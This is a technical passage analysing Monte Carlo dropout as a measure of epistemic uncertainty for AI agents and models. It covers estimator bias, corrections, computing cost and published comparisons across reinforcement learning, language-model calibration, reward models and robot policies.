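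Assume first that the developer can read off exact action probabilities under each mask. Let p_∞ be the average distribution over all masks, I the score that all masks would give, and I_K the score from K random masks. The average of H(p_k) over the K masks is correct on average. H(p̄) is too low on average, because p̄ fluctuates around p_∞ and entropy is concave, so the average entropy of fluctuating distributions is below the entropy of their average. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the exact shortfall:

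I − E[I_K] = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p_∞)],

where E averages over the possible draws of K masks.

For small disagreements, the variance formula for the score gives the size of the shortfall. Let v(a) be the variance of p_k(a) across all masks, so that I ≈ ½ Σ_a v(a)/p_∞(a). The average of K independent masks has variance v(a)/K, so the shortfall is about I/K and

E[I_K] ≈ (1 − 1/K) I.

Five masks underestimate the score by about a fifth on average, and ten by about a tenth. When half of all masks give RUN a probability of 0.7 and half give it 0.3, the true score is 0.082 nats, and five random masks give 0.066 on average. The score varies a lot between sets of five. It is 0.079 if the masks split three to two, 0.053 if they split four to one, and 0 if all five are of the same kind, which has a probability of 1 in 16.

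The underestimate is larger when the disagreement comes from a few unusual masks. If the agent's knowledge of the in-house tool depends on a single unit, and one mask in ten drops that unit, the true score is 0.091 nats. With five masks, there is a 59% chance that none of them drops the unit, which gives a score of zero. The expected score is 0.061 nats, a third too low.

The score also cannot exceed ln K, and Christensen and colleagues show that using few masks lowers the maximum further when each mask is nearly certain. If the average probability of RUN is 0.99, a hundred masks can produce a score of 0.056 nats. Five masks can produce at most 0.016 nats, which happens when four give RUN a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.95.

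Christensen and colleagues reduce the shortfall with the jackknife, which recomputes the average while leaving out each mask in turn. With p̄_{−k} for the average without mask k, it replaces H(p̄) by

K H(p̄) − ((K − 1)/K) Σ_k H(p̄_{−k}).

The jackknife cancels the part of the error that is proportional to 1/K, without further runs of the model. On two standard image datasets, it made the average score nearly constant as the number of predictions grew, except when there were fewer predictions than classes. Individual corrected scores can still be far off. For the four masks in the in-house-tool example, the jackknife raises the score from 0.429 to 0.551 nats, which implies a total uncertainty of 0.815 nats, above the maximum of 0.693 for two actions. If no mask drops the crucial unit, the jackknife leaves the score at zero.

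### Too few sampled actions

Now suppose the developer draws N actions under each mask and uses their frequencies as p_k. Estimated entropies are then too low, for the same reason as before: the frequencies fluctuate around the true probabilities. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the usual estimate of this error, the Miller–Madow approximation, from the same expansion. The frequency of action a has variance p(a)(1 − p(a))/N, so the shortfall is about

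½ Σ_a p(a)(1 − p(a)) / (N p(a)) = (1/2N) Σ_a (1 − p(a)) = (m − 1)/(2N).

Suppose all the masks agree, so that the true score is zero. Each mask's estimated entropy is too low by (m − 1)/(2N). The average distribution uses all NK samples, so its entropy is too low by only (m − 1)/(2NK). Subtracting the mask entropies, which are further below their true values, leaves a positive score of about

(m − 1)/(2N) − (m − 1)/(2NK) = (m − 1)(K − 1)/(2NK).

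With four actions, ten masks and ten samples per mask, this is 27/200 = 0.135 nats, which is more than the 0.082 nats of a real, moderate disagreement.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the same expression for any two discrete variables. In an example with three age groups of drivers and four classes of insurance claim, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, and the error with 100 policyholders is about 0.03 nats. Such errors can affect published results. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly adjectives are associated with the grammatical gender of the nouns they describe, a better estimator lowered the estimated association for Spanish from 20.5% to 10.5% of its possible maximum.

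Adding masks does not help with this error. For small disagreements, the two errors combine to

E[estimated score] ≈ (1 − 1/K) [I + (m − 1)/(2N)],

so as K grows the estimate settles at a value that is too high by (m − 1)/(2N). Bringing the sampling error below 0.01 nats with four actions and ten masks takes about 135 samples per mask, or 1,350 responses for one decision. At the other extreme, an agent that samples one action per mask always has an estimated entropy of zero for each mask. The score is then just the entropy of the pooled sample, and the harmless logs look like a case of severe disagreement.

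Studies of language models without dropout masks have found that entropy estimates from few samples are too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found this for a popular measure, the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the estimated entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64.

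*Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) shows that when there are few samples per possible outcome, entropy estimates vary little from one set of samples to the next but are all too low by a similar amount. Repeating the measurement therefore may not reveal the error.

### Where the approximation fails

The Miller–Madow approximation depends only on the number of actions and samples, so it gives the same error for an even distribution and a lopsided one. Paninski also gives an exact formula for the expected entropy estimate, which sums over the possible counts of each action. Applied to ten masks that agree, with ten samples each, it gives the following errors in the score:

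| Probabilities of the four actions | Miller–Madow (nats) | Exact (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| 0.99, and 0.0033 for each of the others | 0.135 | 0.022 |

In the near-certain case, most masks produce the same action in all ten samples, so sampling noise inflates the score only slightly. The approximation overestimates this inflation by a factor of six, and subtracting the approximate value would usually make the score negative.

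The correction also fails when possible outcomes far outnumber samples, as with free-form commands. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to tables of counts. In the very sparse tables, the correction averaged 3.7 bits (2.6 nats) and pushed some estimates of mutual information below zero, to as low as −3.2 bits. The paper points out that other standard corrections fail "silently", because their results look plausible. According to Paninski, when samples are extremely scarce, the Miller–Madow correction recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy and the jackknife only one nat, however much is missing.

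More elaborate corrections can be worse than none for an agent with two actions. *Entropy estimates of small data sets* (2008) used short sequences of zeros and ones to test an estimator designed for outcomes with small probabilities. The estimator had a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected estimate because one of two outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

### Removing or measuring the sampling error

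The best remedy is to avoid sampling actions. If the list of actions is fixed and the model's probabilities are accessible, the developer can compute each p_k exactly, which leaves only the error from using too few masks. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) likewise replaces sampled outcomes with an exact sum when there are finitely many possible outcomes. However, exact scoring does not remove the random variation between reasoning texts.

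Subtracting (m − 1)(K − 1)/(2NK) takes no extra computation and works reasonably well when every action has a fair chance of appearing several times under each mask.

A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. The developer pools the NK sampled actions, randomly assigns N of them to each of the K masks, and recomputes the score. Shuffling removes any real relation between masks and actions, so the shuffled scores show what sampling error alone would produce. After many shuffles, the mean of these scores estimates the error, and the fraction at least as high as the original score is a p-value for the hypothesis that all masks give the same action distribution. The test needs no further model runs, and it adapts to lopsided distributions because it uses the actions the agent chose.

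Neuroscientists use this method to measure how much information neurons carry. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles per cell, subtracted the mean shuffled value, and counted a cell as informative only if its original value exceeded every shuffled value. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that this subtracts slightly too much when the true information is high. For example, if half of an agent's masks always choose RUN and half always choose ASK, sampling actions adds no error, but the shuffled groups contain both actions and have positive scores, so subtracting their mean makes the estimate too low.

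Bâ describes a quicker version of the test. If all masks agree and N is large enough, 2NK times the score approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (m − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. With four actions, ten masks and ten samples per mask, the score has to exceed about 0.20 nats to be significant at the 5% level. If the true score were 0.082, the estimate would exceed this threshold only about half the time. If the masks agreed throughout a 30-step task, testing every step would still produce 1.5 false positives on average.

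A developer can check the whole procedure with a control run that turns dropout off and leaves everything else unchanged, including the number of groups and samples. With exact probabilities and no sampled reasoning, the score should be zero apart from rounding, and anything larger indicates a fault in the code. With sampled actions, the control score shows how much of the original score could arise without masks. It may understate the sampling error in the original run, because the model may be more certain with dropout off. The control doubles the computation, whereas shuffling adds almost none.

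### Computing cost

A forward pass is one run of the network. A single pass can read a whole prompt, but writing a response takes one pass per token. An ordinary agent that writes 200 tokens per step therefore needs 6,000 passes for a 30-step task. The table gives the number of passes for ten masks, four actions and, where actions are sampled, ten samples per mask.

| Method | Passes per step | Passes for 30 steps |
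|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the action labels | 10 | 300 |
| Score the full text of each action | 40 | 1,200 |
| Sample actions of 20 tokens | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| Sample 200 tokens of reasoning and action | 20,000 | 600,000 |
| The same, with a dropout-off control | 40,000 | 1,200,000 |

A pass over a long prompt takes more computation than a pass that adds one token. Agents normally store the results of processing the prompt and reuse them, but those results differ between masks unless dropout acts only near the output. With ten masks and a 5,000-token prompt, the model has to process 50,000 tokens before it can score anything. Keeping the same ten masks for the whole task would let the agent reuse the stored results for each mask, but would take ten times the memory.

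Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run at the same time, so with enough hardware the delay need not grow with K. The total computation still grows with K. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes repeated passes of a large model as a serious obstacle where speed or scale matters, and investigates a substitute that needs less computation. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators that reduce the computation needed to estimate moments of a dropout network's output, such as its mean, but the score also requires entropies.

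The benefit of extra masks may level off early. In medical image segmentation, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that going from 5 to 10 passes raised the AUROC of the uncertainty score from 0.811 to 0.836. Thirty passes took three times as long as ten and reached 0.838. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) chose the number of passes by increasing it from 10 to 100 until the average uncertainty changed little. This check is sensible with exact probabilities, but with sampled actions the score settles at too high a value as masks are added.

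### Thresholds and rankings

Some uses of the score compare it with a fixed threshold, while others only pick out the states with the highest scores. Jain and Bates point out that many common tests, including AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores.

Using too few masks mainly causes problems when the score is compared with a threshold. Suppose an agent asks for help when its score exceeds 0.1 nats, and the true score is 0.12. With twenty masks the score averages 0.114 and the agent asks, but with five it averages 0.096 and the agent usually doesn't. Using few masks can also change how states rank, because the fraction of the score lost varies between states. The state in which one mask in ten drops a crucial unit has a higher true score than the 0.7/0.3 state (0.091 against 0.082), but with five masks its expected score is lower (0.061 against 0.066).

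Sampling error can change the ranking of states because it adds more to the estimate when there are more actions. With ten masks and ten samples each, the approximate error is 0.045 nats for two actions and 0.315 for eight, so a state with eight actions can rank first even if the masks agree completely. The error also varies between states with the same number of actions. With four actions, it is 0.156 nats when all are equally likely and 0.022 when one is nearly certain. The ranking therefore moves closer to a ranking by total uncertainty, which the subtraction was supposed to prevent. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes a similar distortion in neural recordings, where the error is larger for cells that fire less often.

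A developer can account for any error that is the same for every state by choosing the threshold using states measured with the same K, N and action list as in deployment. Correcting errors that differ between states requires exact probabilities or a separate set of shuffles for each state.

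## Tests against missing data and against other methods

A developer with enough masks and exact probabilities can compute the score accurately, but it may still fail to rise where knowledge is missing. Small regression problems allow a direct test, because the experimenter knows where the training data lie and can compare dropout with a good approximation to the posterior. No such reference exists for large language models and robot policies, so researchers use less direct tests, such as whether disagreement predicts mistakes, and they usually measure variance or calibration instead of mutual information.

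### Regression with a gap in the data

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares Monte Carlo dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled from an approximate posterior. Each method fitted a curve, the sum of a sine and a random quadratic, to 15, 50 or 150 training points. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units, both with a dropout rate of 0.15. The paper compares the variance of the methods' predictions, drawn as a 95% interval around the mean.

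Both reference methods gave narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval had about the same width everywhere, and in places it was narrower away from the data than near them. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout interval, but it was still no wider in the gap than elsewhere. Some widening is correct, since noisier data determine a curve less precisely, and the Gaussian process's interval also widened near the data.

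In a two-dimensional version, the network was trained on 10,000 points outside a circle and none inside it. Its predictions inside the circle were badly wrong, yet the variance across dropout masks was the same as outside.

Djupskås and colleagues limit their conclusion to the problems and implementation they tested, and say that rejecting the method would take further experiments. They also kept the weight decay fixed as the number of data points grew from 15 to 150, so they tested dropout as developers often use it rather than as Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires. But Foong and colleagues also found that dropout uncertainty was about the same between clusters of data as near them.

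The result has a direct consequence for a policy with two actions, because its log-odds are a regression output. If the log-odds of RUN have a small variance V across masks, and the average probability of RUN is p, the formula for small disagreements gives

I ≈ ½ p(1 − p) V.

If V were 0.2 in every state, as flat as the dropout intervals in the regression test, the score would be 0.025 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.009 at p = 0.9, whether or not the training data covered the state. Subtracting the average entropy from total uncertainty would then leave the ranking of states unchanged.

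An older experiment in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) found a different problem. The researchers needed uncertainty estimates for an agent that learns to play video games, and first tried several methods on 20 noisy points with a gap between 0.6 and 0.8. The bootstrap used 50 networks, each starting from different random weights and trained on a different resample of the data, and its spread looked reasonable. With dropout, the average prediction in the gap went far outside the range of the data, the curves for individual masks were spiky, and the spread fell almost to zero near the data. The researchers judged these results by eye from plots of the predictions.

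They came to see the collapse near the data as expected with dropout. If several training points have similar inputs but very different outputs, squared error pulls the prediction under every mask towards the mean of those outputs. They add that the collapse need not be a failure to approximate a Gaussian process, since any method that assumes the same noise everywhere could show the same collapse.

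The same thing can happen in a policy. Suppose the training data contain one demonstration of RUN and one of ASK in the same state. A large network trained to convergence can give RUN a probability of 0.5 under every mask, so the score is zero. With a uniform prior on the probability of RUN, the mutual information under the exact posterior is 0.110 nats after these two demonstrations and 0.0025 nats after a hundred of each. The dropout score would be zero in both cases, so it would not distinguish a state with two demonstrations from one with two hundred.

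The two experiments gave conflicting results on how dropout behaves near the data, possibly because the networks were trained and regularised differently. Dropout did not match the reference methods in either experiment.

### Masks compared with training seeds

Djupskås and colleagues also trained the dropout network from several random seeds. Each network's interval stayed flat, but the average curves differed, especially where data were scarce. Pooling the predictions of all the networks therefore gave an interval that widened in the gap, much like those of the Bayesian methods. The match was closer when the researchers trained the networks without dropout.

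The pooled variance is the average variance across masks within a network plus the variance between the networks' average predictions. The first term was flat, so the pooled variance rose in the gap because the networks' average predictions differed more there.

Mutual information splits in the same way. Let J be the network and M the mask:

I(A; J, M | s) = I(A; J | s) + I(A; M | J, s).

Suppose a developer trains two log-clearing agents from different seeds and asks both about the in-house tool. Two equally likely masks of the first agent give RUN probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95, and two masks of the second give 0.05 and 0.15. The total score is 0.383 nats, of which the choice of agent contributes 0.368 and the masks 0.014. A developer who had trained only one agent would measure only 0.014 nats and conclude that the agent had little epistemic uncertainty about the tool.

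Jain and Bates's analysis of ensembles supports the same conclusion, because the seed accounted for most of the disagreement they measured. Computing the two terms separately on familiar and unfamiliar states would show whether the dropout masks add anything for a particular model, but this requires more than one training run, which dropout was supposed to avoid.

### Unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning

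*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) tested dropout in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates an agent on its own most recent behaviour. PPO doesn't maximise the likelihood of a fixed dataset, so the variational derivation doesn't cover these agents, but disagreement between an agent's dropout samples could still be informative.

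The agents controlled four simulated bodies and played four Atari games. The researchers created unfamiliar states for the bodies by changing gravity, friction or limb size. For the games, they took frames from recordings of people playing levels the agents had never reached. They measured how well disagreement separated unfamiliar states from familiar ones.

They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of each action's output across four masks or networks, averaged over actions, rather than as mutual information. As a check, they also computed the largest symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two action distributions, which is also not mutual information, and got very similar results.

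The comparison included an ensemble of four networks and Masksembles, a method that applies a small, fixed set of partly overlapping masks during both training and inference. The table gives each agent's reward as a percentage of an ordinary PPO agent's reward, and its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states.

| Task | Reward: dropout | Reward: Masksembles | Reward: ensemble | AUROC: dropout | AUROC: Masksembles | AUROC: ensemble |
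|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 87% | 23% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 48% | 94% | 19% | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 22% | 79% | 4% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 44% | 85% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 88% | 90% | 3% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 90% | 77% | 9% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 96% | 111% | 44% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 82% | 68% | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

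Bykovets and colleagues attribute these results to a conflict between learning and detection. PPO works best when a network learns from its own behaviour. If the masks or networks tend to produce different actions, each one learns largely from the others' behaviour, and the reward falls. But if they all tend to produce the same actions, there is no disagreement to identify unfamiliar states. Masksembles lets the developer adjust this balance by choosing how much the masks overlap.

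On HalfCheetah and Ant, dropout had an AUROC below 0.5 because the masks tended to agree more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. An agent that asked for help when its masks disagreed would therefore tend to ask in familiar states, where it needed help less. A search over 190 configurations for each method and robot found some dropout agents with good rewards, but fewer than for Masksembles, and they were worse at detecting unfamiliar states.

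The Atari results are more favourable. They are also closer to the case of a language-model policy, because the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Dropout averaged an AUROC of 0.72 over the four games. The entropy of the average action distribution did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53 even for the best method. In these games, disagreement therefore contained information about unfamiliarity that total uncertainty lacked.

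These results don't show that dropout is better than an ensemble in general, because the ensembles hardly learned to play. Bykovets and colleagues attribute this to training all four networks on shared experience. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.98 on Walker2d is misleading because the agent had collapsed to behaviour with almost no variety, which made any other state easy to recognise. Training the networks separately raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.40 to 0.67 in Ms. Pac-Man but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.39 on Swimmer.

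### Calibration of fine-tuned language models

For language models, most comparisons with dropout concern calibration. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They compared ordinary LoRA and dropout with several alternatives:

- A checkpoint ensemble averages the predictions of models saved at different points of one training run.
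- Temperature scaling divides a single model's log-probabilities by a constant chosen after training.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained adapter weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises in each direction.
- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for adapter weights during training.
- Bayesian-LoRA, the paper's own method, learns a distribution over small matrices from which it generates the adapter.

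The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, averaged over the six question sets. The last column is for models fine-tuned on elementary science questions and then tested on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health.

| Method | Six question sets | Four new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 18.0 | 35.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.3 | 35.0 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 15.2 | 30.7 |
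| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| BLoB | 5.1 | 19.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.0 | 15.2 |

Dropout hardly reduced the calibration error in either test. On the computer science questions, the dropout model answered 42% correctly and had a calibration error of 34 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 76%. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, dropout lowered the calibration error from 12.2 to 11.9 points, while Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 5.8.

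Averaging over masks makes a prediction less confident than the typical mask only if the masks favour different answers. If one mask gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.9, the average is 0.85, the same as the masks' average confidence. If the second mask instead gives answer B 0.9 and A 0.1, the masks' average confidence is still 0.85, but the averaged distribution gives A only 0.45 and B at most 0.55. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, dropout's small effect suggests that its masks rarely favoured different answers, in this case even on unfamiliar subjects.

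Calibration and mutual information are different properties. Temperature scaling uses one network with fixed weights, so there is no disagreement and the mutual information is zero for every question, yet it cut the average calibration error from 18.0 to 6.4 points. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a method detects missing knowledge, whether the method is dropout or the Bayesian adapters. Dropout could also be badly calibrated and still give higher scores, however small, to questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Lin and colleagues did not test whether it does.

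### Reward models

*RewardUQ* compares ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, which developers use to train language models towards responses that people prefer. It measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the reward. In the dropout version, the reward is a constant times the difference between a response's log-probability under a fine-tuned language model and its log-probability under the original model. A dropout layer just before the output layer is active in both training and use, so the reward varies with the dropout mask. The other methods are an ensemble of LoRA adapters and two that leave the language model fixed: an ensemble of small networks on top of it and a Bayesian linear layer.

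The evaluation turns each reward into an interval, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. A model counts as confident about which of two responses is better if the intervals for their rewards do not overlap. Confident correct judgements raise the ranking score, and confident wrong ones lower it.

The Bayesian linear layer scored best in most settings, but not all, helped by starting from models already tuned to judge responses. When the researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models, dropout and the adapter ensemble did better than the methods that left the language model fixed. The starting model and its size affected the results more than the uncertainty method did.

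A method can get a high ranking score even if its standard deviation is no higher where knowledge is missing. Suppose the standard deviation were the same number u for every response, and the intervals extended β standard deviations each way. Two intervals would then be separate whenever the mean rewards differed by more than 2βu, so judgements with a large gap in rewards would be classed as confident. Large gaps tend to go with correct judgements, so the ranking score could still be high. The paper's separate check on the intervals penalises those that are too narrow but not those that are too wide, so it would not reveal a constant standard deviation either.

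The standard deviation of a reward can also be high when all the masks rank the responses the same way. If one mask gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4, each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2.1 across the masks, but the first response scores higher by 1 under both. The paper adds a penalty to its ensembles to keep such shared shifts small. An action distribution does not have this problem, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes any factor that all actions share.

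### Robot policies

Of the systems in these tests, robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input are the most similar to language-model agents. They are often too large to retrain several times. Many output continuous movements, so researchers measure the variance of those movements instead of the entropy over discrete choices.

Lee and Har considered dropout a poor fit for models trained without it. They compared their own method, which changes a model's weights at random, with other methods in 6,000 simulated trials. They varied the positions of objects, their appearance or the surroundings. Disagreement between five versions of the policy predicted failures with an average AUROC of 0.866.

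Repeated sampling from the unaltered policy reached 0.814, and an entropy measure based on the same kind of sampling reached 0.843. Both methods keep the weights fixed, so they cannot measure disagreement between models. Their results were still close to those from changing the weights, which shows that a score can predict failures well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. In 50 trials on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup of an unfamiliar colour, the method that changes the weights reached 0.862. A detector of unfamiliar inputs that does not use disagreement between policies reached 0.948.

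Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do without disagreement altogether. They compare the policy's internal representation z of the current situation with the representations Z of its training demonstrations:

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z).

Here k measures similarity and equals 1 for identical inputs, K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, and it depends only on the inputs in the demonstrations. It is close to 1 far from all of them. If the only similar demonstrations are n exact copies of the current situation, the formula reduces to

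u = λ / (n + λ).

With λ = 0.01, the uncertainty is about 0.01 after one demonstration and 0.001 after ten. It falls as demonstrations accumulate, which dropout at a fixed rate does not guarantee.

In simulated household tasks, this measure worked about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies for ranking tasks by failure rate, selecting useful new demonstrations and identifying situations to hand to a stronger policy. It was up to about 50 times faster to compute. However, it assumes that the policy represents unfamiliar situations differently from familiar ones, and an unfamiliar situation may not lead to failure.

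Keller and colleagues also found a weakness in the standard benchmark for such scores. A score can do well on it mainly by recognising which tasks have few relevant demonstrations. The benchmark is a poor test of whether the score can identify risky situations within a task, because the outcome of each attempt varies a lot by chance. Pooling different tasks can hide the same problem in a language-model agent. Suppose the agent fails at half of its database tasks and at few of its others. A score that is higher for every database task would have a good AUROC, but it could not show on which database requests the agent should ask a question. Comparing scores within each kind of task would reveal this.

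### Sensitivity to the dropout rate

Djupskås and colleagues cite Verdoja and Kyrki's *Notes on the behavior of MC dropout* (2020) as finding that results depend strongly on the dropout settings. Part of this dependence follows from the formulas. If dropout acts only before the output layer, the variance of the log-odds is proportional to d/(1 − d), where d is the drop rate. When disagreements are small, the score is proportional to that variance, so raising the rate in a trained model from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the score by 2.25, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the score by 9.

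So a state with a score of 0.06 nats at a dropout rate of 0.1 would score about 0.135 at a rate of 0.2. An agent that asks for help above 0.1 nats would start asking for help in that state, even though neither its knowledge nor the state had changed. The ranking of states would stay roughly the same, because all small scores grow by the same factor. If dropout is applied in several layers, or the model is retrained at each rate, the average predictions also change, and the ranking can change too.

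In Bykovets and colleagues' experiments, agents with higher dropout rates were not noticeably better at detecting unfamiliar states. They generally earned lower rewards, though some did well at a rate of 0.2.

The strength of Lee and Har's weight changes, their counterpart to the drop rate, strongly affected the ranking. The best strength was 0.6 for one policy and 0.05 for another. On the real robot, a fine-tuned version of the first policy did best at 0.1, with an AUROC of 0.75. At 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, which means successful attempts tended to have higher scores than failures. These figures come from only 30 trials, but the drop is large. Lee and Har chose the strength using recordings of 20 successes and 10 failures. The method needs no further training of the policy, but tuning it this way requires recordings of the robot failing.

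## Whether disagreement over actions is epistemic uncertainty

If every dropout mask were an exact draw from the posterior and the developer could compute the score without error, the score would equal I(A; W | s, D), the mutual information between the action and the network's parameters. That would establish the first three premises, but not the fourth, that disagreement over actions reflects missing knowledge.

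### What one more label would teach

The main argument for the score, as for BALD, is that it equals the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters if someone revealed the correct action in state s and the model updated its posterior by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose every probability of RUN between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, the average entropy is 0.5 nats, and the score is their difference, 0.193 nats. Seeing one correct action, whether RUN or ASK, lowers the entropy of the unknown probability by the same 0.193 nats.

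*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes this short-run gain from the long-run gain, which is how much unlimited data would lower the entropy of the prediction. The long-run gain is 0.693 nats if competent operators always ask in this state, and zero if they ask half the time. The score of 0.193 is the average long-run gain over all the possibilities, so it is 0.5 nats too low in the first case and 0.193 too high in the second.

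In simulations with models simple enough for exact updating, they found that the BALD score tracked the short-run gain more closely than the long-run gain. They suggest that this is why BALD is useful in active learning. Someone choosing the next few labels mainly needs to know how much the model will learn from those labels. In their experiments, selecting training data by BALD worked better than selecting it by total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty tended to be the better estimate of the long-run gain.

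The argument assumes that someone observes the correct action and that the model learns from it. In active learning, a person supplies the label. An agent that samples RUN from its own policy gets no such label, because its choice is evidence about the dropout mask and not about whether RUN was correct. The agent may see the consequences of the deletion, but a missing log might cause no trouble until the next crash. Asking the user can identify the correct action, but a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed, so the answer enters the prompt and helps in one conversation without changing the posterior.

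The argument also depends on reading the action distribution as a prediction of the correct action. This is reasonable for a policy trained on good demonstrations, but less so for one trained with rewards, because its probabilities reflect which actions earned more reward in training.

### Properties that mutual information lacks

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) propose, among other properties, that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when all action distributions are equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is only 0.193 nats in that state, out of a possible 0.693. The average entropy, supposedly the aleatoric part, accounts for the other 72% of total uncertainty before the policy has seen any data.

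The score reaches 0.693 when half the posterior gives RUN probability 1 and the other half gives ASK probability 1. Wimmer and colleagues point out that this posterior is informative, because under it one of the two actions is certainly correct. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

The information-gain interpretation explains both numbers. One observation would settle the choice between two certainties, as with the button that lights up red or green, but it would only slightly narrow down a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares four authors with the first, acknowledges that the requirement about complete ignorance is controversial.

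A second property is that moving the whole belief up or down, without changing its spread, should leave epistemic uncertainty the same. Mutual information fails this too, but the effect in Wimmer and colleagues' example is small. If the probability of RUN is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the score is 0.027 nats, and for the range from 0.45 to 0.85 it is 0.030. (They print 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but both values round to 0.04.)

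Toure and Stephens (2026) defend this sensitivity to location in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. It arises because mutual information gives extra weight to small probabilities. If an action has an average probability of 0.01, the variance of its probability cannot exceed 0.0099, so variance alone would barely reflect even strong disagreement between the models.

Wimmer and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that spreading out the belief while keeping its average fixed can lower mutual information, which would be a serious defect. Such a spread leaves H(p̄) unchanged and cannot raise the average entropy, because entropy is concave, so mutual information cannot fall. Sale and colleagues prove this in their appendix. The example that Wimmer and colleagues give does not keep the average fixed. It moves from an even split between probabilities of 0.45 and 0.95 to complete ignorance, which changes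 the average from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information rises from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, doubt that researchers should start from axioms. They derive uncertainty measures from the choice of model and loss function, so that logarithmic loss leads to mutual information and squared error leads to a variance. Someone who dislikes a property of mutual information can choose a different loss. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) instead constructs measures to satisfy a revised list of axioms. In that framework, spreading out a belief can lower total uncertainty, which violates Wimmer and colleagues' axioms.

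### The average and the policy that acts

Schweighofer and colleagues prefer the pairwise measure because the average may not match any plausible model. In their later paper, Schweighofer and colleagues add that the right measure depends on which model makes the prediction. This matters for agents, because a developer might use masks only to compute the score and let a single network choose the action. If p_act is that network's action distribution, a measure of its disagreement with the alternatives is

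(1/K) Σ_k KL(p_act ‖ p_k).

Suppose nine masks in ten give RUN a probability of 0.01 and the tenth gives it 0.99. The score is 0.286 nats. If the acting network also gives RUN 0.01, its average divergence from the masks is 0.45 nats. If it gives RUN 0.99, the average divergence is 4.05 nats. The score is the same in both cases because p_act does not appear in its formula.

In tests on images, measures of this kind were best at predicting the mistakes of a single network, while other measures did better when the prediction was the average of all the networks. The differences were small. When a single network abstained on its most uncertain images, the measure above gave an area under the accuracy curve of 88.2, compared with 88.1 for mutual information.

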